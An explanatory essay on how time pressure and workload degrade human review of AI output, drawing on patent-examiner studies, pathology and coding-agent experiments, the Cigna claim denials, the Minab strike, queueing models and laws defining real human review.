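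An examiner who rose from grade 7 to grade 14 granted 9 to 19 percentage points more of her applications, depending on how the researchers controlled for experience and other factors. The office as a whole granted 68%. She also seems to have searched less. Of the earlier documents cited in her granted patents, the share she had found herself fell by 4 points. Rejections for obviousness fell by 4.4 points as a share of all her rejections. These take especially long to write because she usually has to combine several earlier documents and argue that a skilled person would have thought of doing the same.

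Time pressure led to more grants because the law puts the burden of proof on the patent office, which must presume that an application qualifies. To refuse it, an examiner has to find a reason and write it down. If she has none when her hours run out, she must grant the patent. An examiner who searches less finds fewer reasons to refuse, so she grants more patents even if her standards have not changed.

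Code review also usually defaults to approval. The payments engineer at the online shop approves a change if she finds nothing wrong with it, so giving her less time should lead to more approvals. Where reviewers need a reason to approve, time pressure should lead to more refusals.

A promotion can change more than the time examiners have. Examiners at the top grades can sign off their own decisions, so they might have become less careful because nobody was checking. Frakes and Wasserman doubt this, because grants also rose after earlier promotions that brought no formal change in supervision, and because the most time-consuming kind of rejection fell the most. They concede that supervisors may have relaxed informally. Growing experience doesn't explain the rise well either, because examiners gradually granted less in the years after a promotion. Those who had spent nine years at grade 14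 had a grant rate about 7 points lower than when they reached it.

The evidence that the extra patents were weak is less clear. Owners have to pay to keep a patent in force, so they tend to let worthless ones lapse. They were 21 percentage points less likely to renew a grade-14 patent than a grade-7 patent after four years, and 42 points less likely after eight. But the study's largest estimate implies that the grant rate rose from about 54% to 73%, so roughly a quarter of the grade-14 patents would be extra. Even if owners had dropped all of these, the renewal rate could have fallen by only about 26 points, so something else must explain part of the eight-year gap.

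### A check from Europe

*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) uses a better measure of quality for drug patents. Drug companies nearly always apply for the same patent in Europe, where the patent office has similar rules but spends more on each application and has examiners work in teams. If the European office refuses an application that the American office granted, the American grant is more likely to be a mistake.

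The researchers looked mainly at secondary patents, which cover features such as a drug's dosage or how patients take it. They compared the patents that examiners granted in the year before a promotion with those they granted in the year after. The share that the European office also allowed averaged 86%, and it fell by 9.7 percentage points after a promotion.

Patents on active ingredients showed no clear fall (2.3 points, within the margin of error). An examiner can search for a chemical structure with good tools and fairly clear rules. But she has to decide for herself where to look, and when to stop, if the question is whether a slow-release version of a known drug was obvious. A reviewer short of time can cut back on that open-ended searching without noticing what she has missed.

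Two other results suggest that the cause was lack of time rather than promotion itself. In February 2010 the office gave every examiner two more hours per application without promoting anyone, and the European office then agreed with more of the secondary patents. The fall after a promotion also seemed smaller when the European office had acted first, since its search report could save the American examiner work.

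The drop in agreement with the European office gradually shrank over the year after a promotion, perhaps because examiners learned to use the shorter time better. A manager who speeds up a team of reviewers might therefore see the worst results first. European examiners also make mistakes, so disagreement between the offices suggests an error but doesn't prove one.

### Ten seconds for a tissue image

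The patent examiners had no AI system to tell them the answer. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested time pressure on experts with AI advice. Twenty-eight experts, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then judged the same images after a two-week break with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown and blurred before it ended, although the experts could still answer late. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was accurate on about half of the images and often well off on the rest.

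One kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI help (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. In 29 others, the AI corrected an expert's mistake. AI help therefore caused more errors than it corrected at the 25% threshold, even though it reduced the average error in the percentages. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate at which wrong advice misled experts must be higher.

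These reversals were no more common with the countdown than without it, with 19 in each condition. The numbers are so small that a true difference of up to about four percentage points in either direction is hard to rule out. The reversals seemed worse under pressure, with final estimates off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but the errors varied so much that chance could easily produce a gap that large, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

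There is firmer evidence in how far the experts moved towards the AI's answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this for each estimate as:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate, and F is the expert's final estimate. If she first said 20%, the AI said 60% and she settled on 40%, her reliance is 20 / (20 + 20), or 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its answer. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less.

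This modest shift may be sensible, since someone who has had ten seconds to look has less reason to trust her own estimate. But the shift also makes her a weaker check on the AI.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same experiment to study confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. When an expert's first estimate was wrong, she gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.60 in her final answer if the AI had made a similar mistake, compared with 0.43 if its figure was far from hers. She was also more confident when the mistakes were similar, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24. A person who tends to make the same mistakes as the AI will therefore find its support especially convincing.

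Rosbach and colleagues report that the countdown appeared to weaken confirmation bias, but their comparison can't separate a weaker bias from greater reliance on the AI. They measured how much further the expert's final answer (F) lay from the AI's figure (A) as the gap between that figure and the expert's first estimate (I) grew. The slope was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. If an expert always gives the AI's figure the same weight, w, whether or not it agrees with her, then F − A = (1 − w)(I − A), and the slope is 1 − w. If she leans more on the AI in every case, the slope falls even though she treats advice that agrees with her no differently from before. The result may just be the rise in reliance again, and the researchers themselves suspect that automation bias took over under pressure.

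A countdown is also an artificial form of time pressure. In a laboratory, the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, and a mistake can affect a patient's treatment.

People respond differently to time pressure. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles and several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who did not. A team that tests its review screen on unhurried people can't assume it will work as well during a rush.

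### Why more time is not enough

If hurry makes people lean on AI, they might lean on it less when they have more time and a reason to use that time. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested the effect of a stronger reason. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in virtual creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone and then again with advice from an AI system, which was wrong about 12 of them. One group read that the disease was mild, and its members could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other group read that it was life-threatening, and its members could earn £4.50 but would start to lose the money if their accuracy fell below 90%.

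With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it gave the wrong answer more often when the AI was wrong. Johnson also examined cases where a person had been right alone and then received wrong advice from the AI. The median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time when the stakes were low and 33% when they were high, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

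Johnson goes further in the abstract, writing that participants increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer. The model's estimates don't quite support this. When the stakes were low, someone who took one standard deviation longer had about three times the odds of keeping a right answer (an odds ratio of 3.09). High stakes multiplied that ratio by 0.32, bringing it to about 1, so people who took longer were then about as likely as others to resist wrong advice.

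It is not clear why the stakes had this effect. Both groups gave the task's importance a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the larger bonus may not have made people care more. It may have made them anxious about a hard target, and anxious people may prefer to share the blame with a machine. The participants were also online workers rather than doctors, with no experience of the disease.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied work closer to code review. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, moving on from each task once the supplied tests passed and they were satisfied with the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the tests did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

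In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the work than run the compulsory tests, but often their checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases but did not recognise it in five of those.

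Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. The longer figure includes the time people spent on the repair, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of review would have caught more defects. Skill seems to have mattered too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six.

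The patent examiners could make better decisions with extra hours because they knew to use the time to search. But the payments engineer could reread the retry code for another hour and still not learn about the bank's one-day limit on labels.

### Long runs and fast rivals

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of an effect quicker than tiredness, a common explanation for such a decline. In some of their tasks, the agent's code visibly failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

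The second figure comes from only six people, so the true effect could be much smaller. But if a single success is enough to make people relax, a reviewer can stop looking closely long before she is tired, and shorter shifts won't prevent that. One of 12 AI users the researchers interviewed beforehand described the same change, examining the system's work at first and then deciding to "let it do it" once it seemed to be doing well.

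The evidence on competition is mostly indirect. Another interviewee said that people who avoid AI tools "will be behind, because others are using AI tools". A third admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. A few remarks don't establish how common this is, but a rival's speed could plausibly make a careful team less careful. Suppose the shop's engineer takes two days to approve a change to the checkout, while a competitor approves similar changes in an hour. The shop can count the sales it loses in those two days but not the double charges that her care prevented, so the competitor's haste will look efficient until it has an accident.

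The organisation that pays for careful review is often not the one that benefits. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time for secondary drug patents would save more in later lawsuits than it would cost. But the Patent Office would pay for the extra hours, while much of the saving would go to companies that avoided lawsuits. An employer can therefore have a good financial reason to hurry reviewers even when giving them more time would benefit others by more than it costs.

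### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The most quoted figure about hurried review is 1.2 seconds, the average time doctors at the health insurer Cigna spent on each claim they rejected through a system called PxDx. The news organisation ProPublica reported the figure in 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, citing internal records that showed more than 300,000 rejections over two months in 2022. PxDx flagged claims whose combination of diagnosis and test or treatment did not match Cigna's list, and the doctors then rejected those claims in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit."

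Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it helped pay doctors faster for common and fairly cheap procedures. It also said that nobody went without care because of the review, which took place after treatment. According to the company, most claims in the system were paid automatically, and the 1.2-second figure covers only those its doctors refused.

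These replies answer some of the criticism. If PxDx only matches codes against a list, the case is evidence about automated rules, not AI. If the list is right and a claim plainly falls outside it, a doctor who spends ten minutes on it may reach the same result. But a patient can need a test the list does not normally allow for her diagnosis, and a doctor would have to open her file to find out. A patient who has already had the treatment can also be left with the bill.

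At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Even a hurried judgment takes longer than 1.2 seconds, so the case fits the definition of nominal review better than it fits the experiments on time pressure. A patent examiner at the highest grade still had ten hours or more for each application.

A patent examiner who did nothing more had to grant the application, whereas a Cigna doctor who did nothing more than click denied the claim. Patients could appeal, but ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of them to do so. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit by Cigna members to go ahead, without settling how the doctors had reached their decisions.

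### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. At least 123 children died, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The newsletter is hostile to the Trump administration. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

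American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. But many people can work on targets at once, and planners may have prepared some long before, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

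Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The article cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. According to Erfan's summary, the military had cut back the office that protects civilians and was using AI for work that once took analysts hours. If this is right, the officers had less time for each target and fewer colleagues to catch their mistakes.

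Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.

Petraeus and the officials may both be correct. A person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation, as the pathologists sometimes did. To judge whether speed mattered, an investigator would need to know how long the person looked at the target, what was on the screen, and whether they could have asked for a newer image. If the images were out of date, an officer with an hour to study them might have approved the same strike. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to get a recent picture or to ask someone who knew what the building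 was.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but by late November it had not published its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. Without those findings, the claim that speed or AI caused the deaths rests mainly on what unnamed officials have told reporters.

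US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has already tightened its targeting rules and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI could catch an outdated record by comparing it with a recent image. But if it relies on the same old records as the targeting system, it will probably repeat the mistake.

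## How many decisions can human reviewers handle?

A team can give each case enough time only if it has enough hours for all the cases it receives. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this as a condition for any institution that reviews AI output:

V × L ≤ C

If V items need review in a given period and each takes L hours of reviewer time at the required depth, the reviewers need V × L hours. If that is more than their capacity of C hours, they must leave some items unread or read each one less thoroughly.

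Suppose the online shop now has eight engineers who each spend five hours a day reviewing changes. A careful review takes 20 minutes, so together they can review 120 changes a day. The shop's agents produce 600 changes a day, and the AI reviewers escalate 15% of them, or 90. Reviewing those takes 30 of the engineers' 40 hours, which leaves time for 30 more reviews. If a person had to approve all 600, the shop would need 40 reviewers.

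A team may not be able to tell from its own records that it has exceeded its capacity. Suppose 10 of the 90 escalated changes are faulty. Careful reviewers who catch 70% of faults will record seven, while hurried reviewers who catch 40% will record four. A manager who sees only the recorded faults could conclude that the agents have improved.

### Why growth overtakes hiring

Naito assumes that the load grows by a fixed percentage each year, while hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity. If the load grows at a rate g, and capacity each year gains a fraction a of its starting level, the load reaches capacity after t years, when

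(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

Here s is today's capacity divided by today's load. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t ln(1 + g) = ln s + ln(1 + at)

The left side starts at zero, and the right side starts above zero because the team has spare capacity. The left side then rises in a straight line, while the right side rises more and more slowly. The left side must therefore eventually overtake the right, however small g is and however large a is.

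The shop's s is 120/90, or 1.33. Suppose its load grows by 30% a year, for example because agents produce 18% more changes and each takes 10% longer to review. If the shop hires nobody, the load exceeds capacity after ln 1.33 / ln 1.3, or about 1.1 years. Adding one reviewer a year delays this to about 1.9 years, and doubling the team to 16 today delays it to 3.7 years. At this growth rate, doubling a team always adds 2.6 years, because the load takes 2.6 years to double.

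If the load grew by 15% a year instead of 30%, the eight reviewers would have nearly twice as long, about 2.1 years, without any hiring.

The mathematics is sound, but Naito calls the condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis" because nobody has measured these quantities in a real institution. There are signs that V is growing. Many of LeadDev's respondents already see review as their bottleneck. Naito also points to Japan's patent office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the rise to AI drafting. But one month's surge does not establish a yearly growth rate, and there is no direct evidence that each item is taking longer to review.

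Naito's argument is about institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and no mechanical test can show that it is right. The shop fits this description less well because it controls its own agents and can test much of their code.

### The queue before the limit

The shop's team stays within its capacity for 1.1 years, but it will feel pressure to hurry well before then. Changes arrive unevenly through the day, and some take much longer to review than others, so a queue forms even when the team has enough hours on average.

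Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a review team as a single server, like one clerk at a counter. In the simplest version of their model, changes arrive at random, review times follow an exponential distribution, and the average wait before a review starts is

ρ / (1 − ρ) service times

where ρ is the share of capacity in use. A service time is how long the team as a whole takes per change, which is 2.5 minutes for the shop (five hours divided by 120).

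Today ρ is 90/120, or 75%, so the average wait is 3 service times, or 7.5 minutes. After a year of 30% growth, the AI reviewers escalate 117 changes a day, which raises ρ to 97.5% and the wait to 39 service times, or about 98 minutes. A 30% increase in load therefore makes the wait 13 times as long. These figures treat the eight human reviewers as one fast server. The standard formula for eight separate servers gives waits of about 4 and 92 minutes.

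The wait grows so sharply because a team needs spare time to recover from a busy spell. At 97.5%, the shop's reviewers have time for only three extra changes a day. If ten extra changes arrive on Monday morning, the team needs more than three days to catch up.

The easiest remedy is to spend less time on each change. If the reviewers cut the time from 20 minutes to 15, they can judge 160 changes a day, ρ falls to 73%, and the average wait drops from 98 minutes to about 5. People waiting for a merge will notice the shorter wait that day, but the extra faults will stay hidden until they cause trouble. The shop's reviewers could easily become more lenient, as the patent examiners did.

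Bartolucci and Vivo show that even a perfectly rational reviewer would check less as the queue grows. In their model, a reviewer glances at a piece of AI output, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and examines it only if that probability is above

π* = θ / (κK)

θ is the cost of the delay that an extra hour of review imposes on everything else in the queue, κ measures how quickly review finds errors, and K is the cost of an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ, so more work passes without any check, and the reviewer spends less time on the rest.

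In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky output becomes more common, and the reviewer goes from examining anything with at least an 11% chance of error to examining only what has at least a 33% chance. The team is still using only 62% of its capacity. These numbers are illustrative, and real reviewers may behave differently. A high enough K would also keep the threshold low, so a hospital should accept longer queues than a shop. But the example shows that a manager can't assume reviews are thorough just because the team has hours to spare.

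### Auditing the changes nobody reads

The shop's reviewers have time for 30 more reviews a day, and no person looks at the 510 changes that the AI reviewers do not escalate. The team could pick 30 of those at random and read them before the changes merge.

Suppose 1% of the 510 changes are faulty, or 5.1 a day. The auditors will see an average of about 0.3 of these a day, and on roughly three days in four they will see none. Even if they catch every fault in the changes they review, they will stop only about 6% of the faulty changes, and the other 4.8 a day will go live.

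The audit is much better at measuring the error rate. In a month of 20 working days, the auditors read 600 changes and should find about six faults. That result would put the true rate between about 0.4% and 2.2%. After three months and 18 faults, the range would narrow to between 0.6% and 1.6%. The shop could then tell whether its AI reviewers were letting through one fault in 100 changes or one in 20, and tighten the escalation rule if necessary.

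These estimates are too low if the auditors miss faults, and they probably will, because people are bad at finding rare faults. Naito suggests regular audits with planted faults to detect any decline in how well people find them. If the auditors find only half of the planted faults, the shop can double its estimate of the real ones, provided the planted faults are about as hard to spot.

The team could instead use its 30 spare reviews on the changes that came closest to escalation. If the AI reviewers' risk scores are at all accurate, those changes contain more than 0.3 faults a day, so the team would stop more faults. But it would learn nothing about the changes that the AI reviewers consider safest, where a shared blind spot would go unnoticed. Dividing the 30 reviews between the two uses would be a sensible compromise.

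A random audit is also easy to drop, because nobody is waiting for the results. After a year of 30% growth, the team has time to audit only three changes a day, while the number of unescalated changes has risen to 663. At that rate, the auditors would come across a faulty change about once every 33 working days. A team that wants to keep its audit has to reserve hours for it, even when the queue of escalated changes is long.

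### Hiring more people or escalating less

Hiring solves the problem only if the number of reviewers grows as fast as the load. At 30% annual growth, the shop would need 23 reviewers after five years and 83 after ten. A company whose revenue grew at the same rate could perhaps pay them. But Bartolucci and Vivo point out that companies are usually short of senior reviewers or a few specialists, not of staff in general. If only two people at the shop understand the payment code, hiring more general staff won't help review it.

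Raising the escalation threshold is quicker and costs nothing at first. If the AI reviewers escalate 10% of changes instead of 15%, the load falls from 90 to 60 a day, which postpones the problem by about 1.5 years. However, the 30 changa day that people no longer read are riskier than average, because the AI reviewers used to escalate them, and any faults in them now go live.

The shop would also have to keep raising the threshold. If the number of changes grew 30% a year, the maximum share that eight reviewers could read would fall from 20% today to 5.4% after five years and 1.5% after ten. Somebody should decide openly whether that is acceptable. Otherwise the team may reach the same figure through small adjustments that each seem reasonable when reviewers are busy.

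### Limits on submissions

A company can also limit how much work enters review. At the present escalation rate of 15%, the shop's eight reviewers can handle escalations from at most 800 changes a day, so the shop could stop its agents from producing more. This limit is simple to enforce, but some useful changes would have to wait.

Limits are harder to impose when the work comes from outside. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, began limiting each person to two submissions a month. A limit like this slows the growth of V, but people may respond by putting more into each submission, which raises L. In 2008 the European Patent Office began charging more for long lists of claims. Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to research that Naito cites. The US Patent Office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 but withdrew it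 two years later, after applicants challenged it in court.

Naito therefore proposes combining a limit per person with a score for how much work each submission will cause. The score uses only features a computer can count, such as the number of claims, pages and references in a patent application. It divides each count by the median for past applications, treats anything below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. An application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Judging the content instead would either use up reviewers' time or rely on another AI system that makes mistakes.

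Anyone who exceeds the limit or scores too high must spend extra time of their own. Naito gives the example of waiting at an office that checks identity documents. If the base time is two hours, an application at eight times the permitted score would mean a 16-hour wait. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours and carry unfinished cases over to the next period, so an overload produces a visible backlog instead of a hidden decline in quality.

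In a simulation with 100,000 sets of assumed values, this design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. If applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, the design did better in fewer than half of the cases. The extra time might achieve little. In the median case, half of the demand still exceeded capacity after ten years with the whole design in place, compared with 82% without it.

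The waiting would be unfair because it would be hardest on applicants with disabilities, those who live far from an office and those in poor countries, while a rich company could pay others to wait. Identity checks would create new personal data to protect. A limit that is reasonable for a journal may be wrong for a court, since people have a right to bring their disputes there. Naito considers these problems serious and does not recommend the waiting scheme as it stands. He suggests that journals and private platforms start with limits per person and a cap on reviewers' hours.

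Naito's main defence is that an overloaded institution rations its attention anyway. It makes people wait longer, reads their work carelessly, or favours applicants with a good reputation, and the people harmed may never know. This is a good argument for open rules of some kind, but it does not show that waiting in an office would be fairer than the hidden rationing it replaces. Naito also acknowledges that nobody has estimated the costs or benefits in any particular field.

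### Loosening review in stages

A team can begin by checking everything and check less as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot of this kind for acne prescriptions. Adults send photographs of their faces and answer questions in Nolla Health's app, and an AI system chooses a treatment. The system can choose only approved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

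For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 400, the AI system prescribes on its own and a physician checks every case afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

Accounts of the details differ. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the last stage, by this account, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case involving a side effect or an escalation. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the middle group at about 500 more patients.

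Before the company can move to the next stage, it must treat enough people and meet three other conditions. ABC News reports that physicians must agree with at least 95% of the prescriptions, no patient may suffer a serious adverse event, and the state must approve the move in writing. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, suggests that such conditions can slow a company's progress. About three months after that pilot began, a practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Its stages are larger, with 250 patients in the first and 1,000 in the second, according to Healthesystems.

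One hundred patients is a small sample for such a decision. If none of them suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm, but not for a drug that can kill. Similarly, if physicians agree with the AI system in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Physicians may also be inclined to go along with a prescription that the AI system has already written.

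Reviewing a 10% sample reduces the reviewers' work by 90%, but at 30% annual growth the work would return to its original level in almost nine years. A sample of fixed size would keep the work constant and measure the error rate almost as well, because precision depends mainly on how many cases the physician reads and very little on their share of the total. A random sample of 600 gives about the same precision for 100,000 prescriptions as for 10,000.

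In the last stage, patients usually get prescriptions that no physician has seen. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company, Nolla, fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Nolla must also follow federal law, which the state cannot waive. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether federal law lets an AI system issue a first prescription.

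The shop could copy the idea for a narrow type of change, such as routine updates to help-page text. It would be riskier for payment code, because those changes vary more than acne prescriptions do, and a customer may not notice a double charge as readily as a patient notices a rash. The shop should also decide in advance what would bring back full review, such as a new version of the AI model, since the first 100 results are evidence only about the system that produced them.

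### Will better AI shrink the load?

The shop's figures are based on AI reviewers always needing to escalate 15% of changes. If the AI systems improve, they might escalate fewer, and the load might never reach capacity. To offset 30% growth, the escalated share would have to fall by about 23% a year, from 15% now to 11.5% next year and 4% after five years. AI systems have improved fast enough to make this plausible. But the shop would need evidence that the changes it no longer escalates are sound, so it would still have to spend hours on audits.

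Naito gives several reasons to doubt that better AI will solve the problem. Errors will not disappear, and people are more likely to miss them as they become rare. Accurate systems also encourage people to submit more work, and someone has to handle the consequences of each decision, such as by writing a reasoned refusal or repairing a fault. In his example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, so the agency makes 50% more harmful approvals (3 × ½ = 1.5).

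That conclusion depends on the numbers he chose. If the error rate fell by three-quarters instead, harmful approvals would fall by a quarter. Naito also assumes that AI tools can speed up reviewers only by a limited amount. If the tools raised the number of sound reviews per hour by 30% every year, capacity would keep pace with the load. Nobody has shown that this will happen. A reviewer who gets faster by trusting the AI more has not gained capacity in Naito's sense, because she no longer reviews to the required depth.

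Bartolucci and Vivo explain that AI help reduces people's load only if reviewing its work and later fixing the errors they missed takes less time than doing the work themselves. In one of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the draft takes almost no human time, but a person reviews it for 30 minutes, and 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that takes about 140 minutes to fix. The average is 51 minutes (30 + 0.15 × 140), a saving of nine minutes.

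Even then, the queue can get longer, because those occasional long repairs hold up everything behind them. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the wait is about 33 minutes when people work by hand and 42 minutes with AI. When more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, the AI-assisted queue is shorter, because the team is so busy that saving an average of nine minutes per task matters more than the long repairs.

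Naito concedes that his argument would be much weaker if programs could completely check a growing share of the work. Those items would no longer need a reviewer, so V would fall. But L might rise, because people would be left with the cases that programs couldn't fully check. If the shop's reviewers received 45 changes a day instead of 90 but spent 40 minutes on each instead of 20, they would still need a combined 30 hours a day.

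## When does the law count human review as real?

A reviewer with too many cases can clear her queue by approving them unread. Laws on automated decisions therefore need a way to determine whether a human review was real. They use five tests, often in combination: whether a person took part, whether she had the power to overrule the system, what information she had, whether she formed her own view, and whether she had enough time.

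Suppose a warehouse company uses an AI system to monitor its staff. The system recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded very little work last week. A second AI system checks the same scanner records and makes the same recommendation. A manager who has the power to refuse sees both recommendations and clicks "approve" after 20 seconds. The packer had spent the week training new staff, who used their own scanners. The shift rota would have shown this, but the manager did not open it.

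### Which rules are in force

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States approach such a case differently across seven sets of rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK has its own version. The EU's Digital Services Act governs online platforms, and its AI Act governs AI systems according to their risk. California has privacy regulations on automated decisions and a new employment law, SB 947. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about work, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and public services.

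| Rule | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | In force since 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Complaints about platforms' decisions | In force since 2024, and since 2023 for the largest platforms |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | In force since February 2026 |
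| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, including systems used to decide on dismissals | Most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Significant decisions, including those about work | Take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consequential decisions, including those about work | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal | Due to take effect on 1 July 2027 |

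Only the first three are in force, so American workers cannot yet rely on any of the new rules. California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The July 2027 date comes from a description of the bill on Allwork.Space, a news site about work, from before he signed it.

Colorado's law replaces a 2024 act that never took effect, and it may be delayed too. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December. A court order also suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

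### An exemption or a duty

Several of these laws treat human review as an exemption. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". An employer can make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the worker explicitly consents. Where the employer relies on a contract or consent, the worker can give her side, contest the outcome and ask for a person to intervene. None of this applies if a person took a real part in the decision.

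California's privacy regulations similarly apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without "human involvement". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that such involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

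This kind of exemption gives a company a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do. If the warehouse can pass off a 20-second review as human involvement, the packer loses rights she would have had against a fully automated decision. Under a strict definition of review, a careless review would not take those rights away.

SB 947 and the AI Act instead require the employer or the maker of the system to provide for human review. Colorado's law combines the two approaches. An employer that can show its manager judged the case independently may be exempt from the law. Otherwise, a worker who loses her job can ask for a human review afterwards.

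### When a person's part is only symbolic

The Digital Services Act has one of the least detailed tests. When a user complains that a platform wrongly removed a post, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The article does not say what the staff must read. A platform could argue that it complies if a qualified team supervises a system that settles thousands of complaints a day, although "not solely" seems to require some human part in each decision.

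The GDPR's wording is no more detailed, but regulators and courts have clarified what it requires. The EU's data protection authorities advise that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

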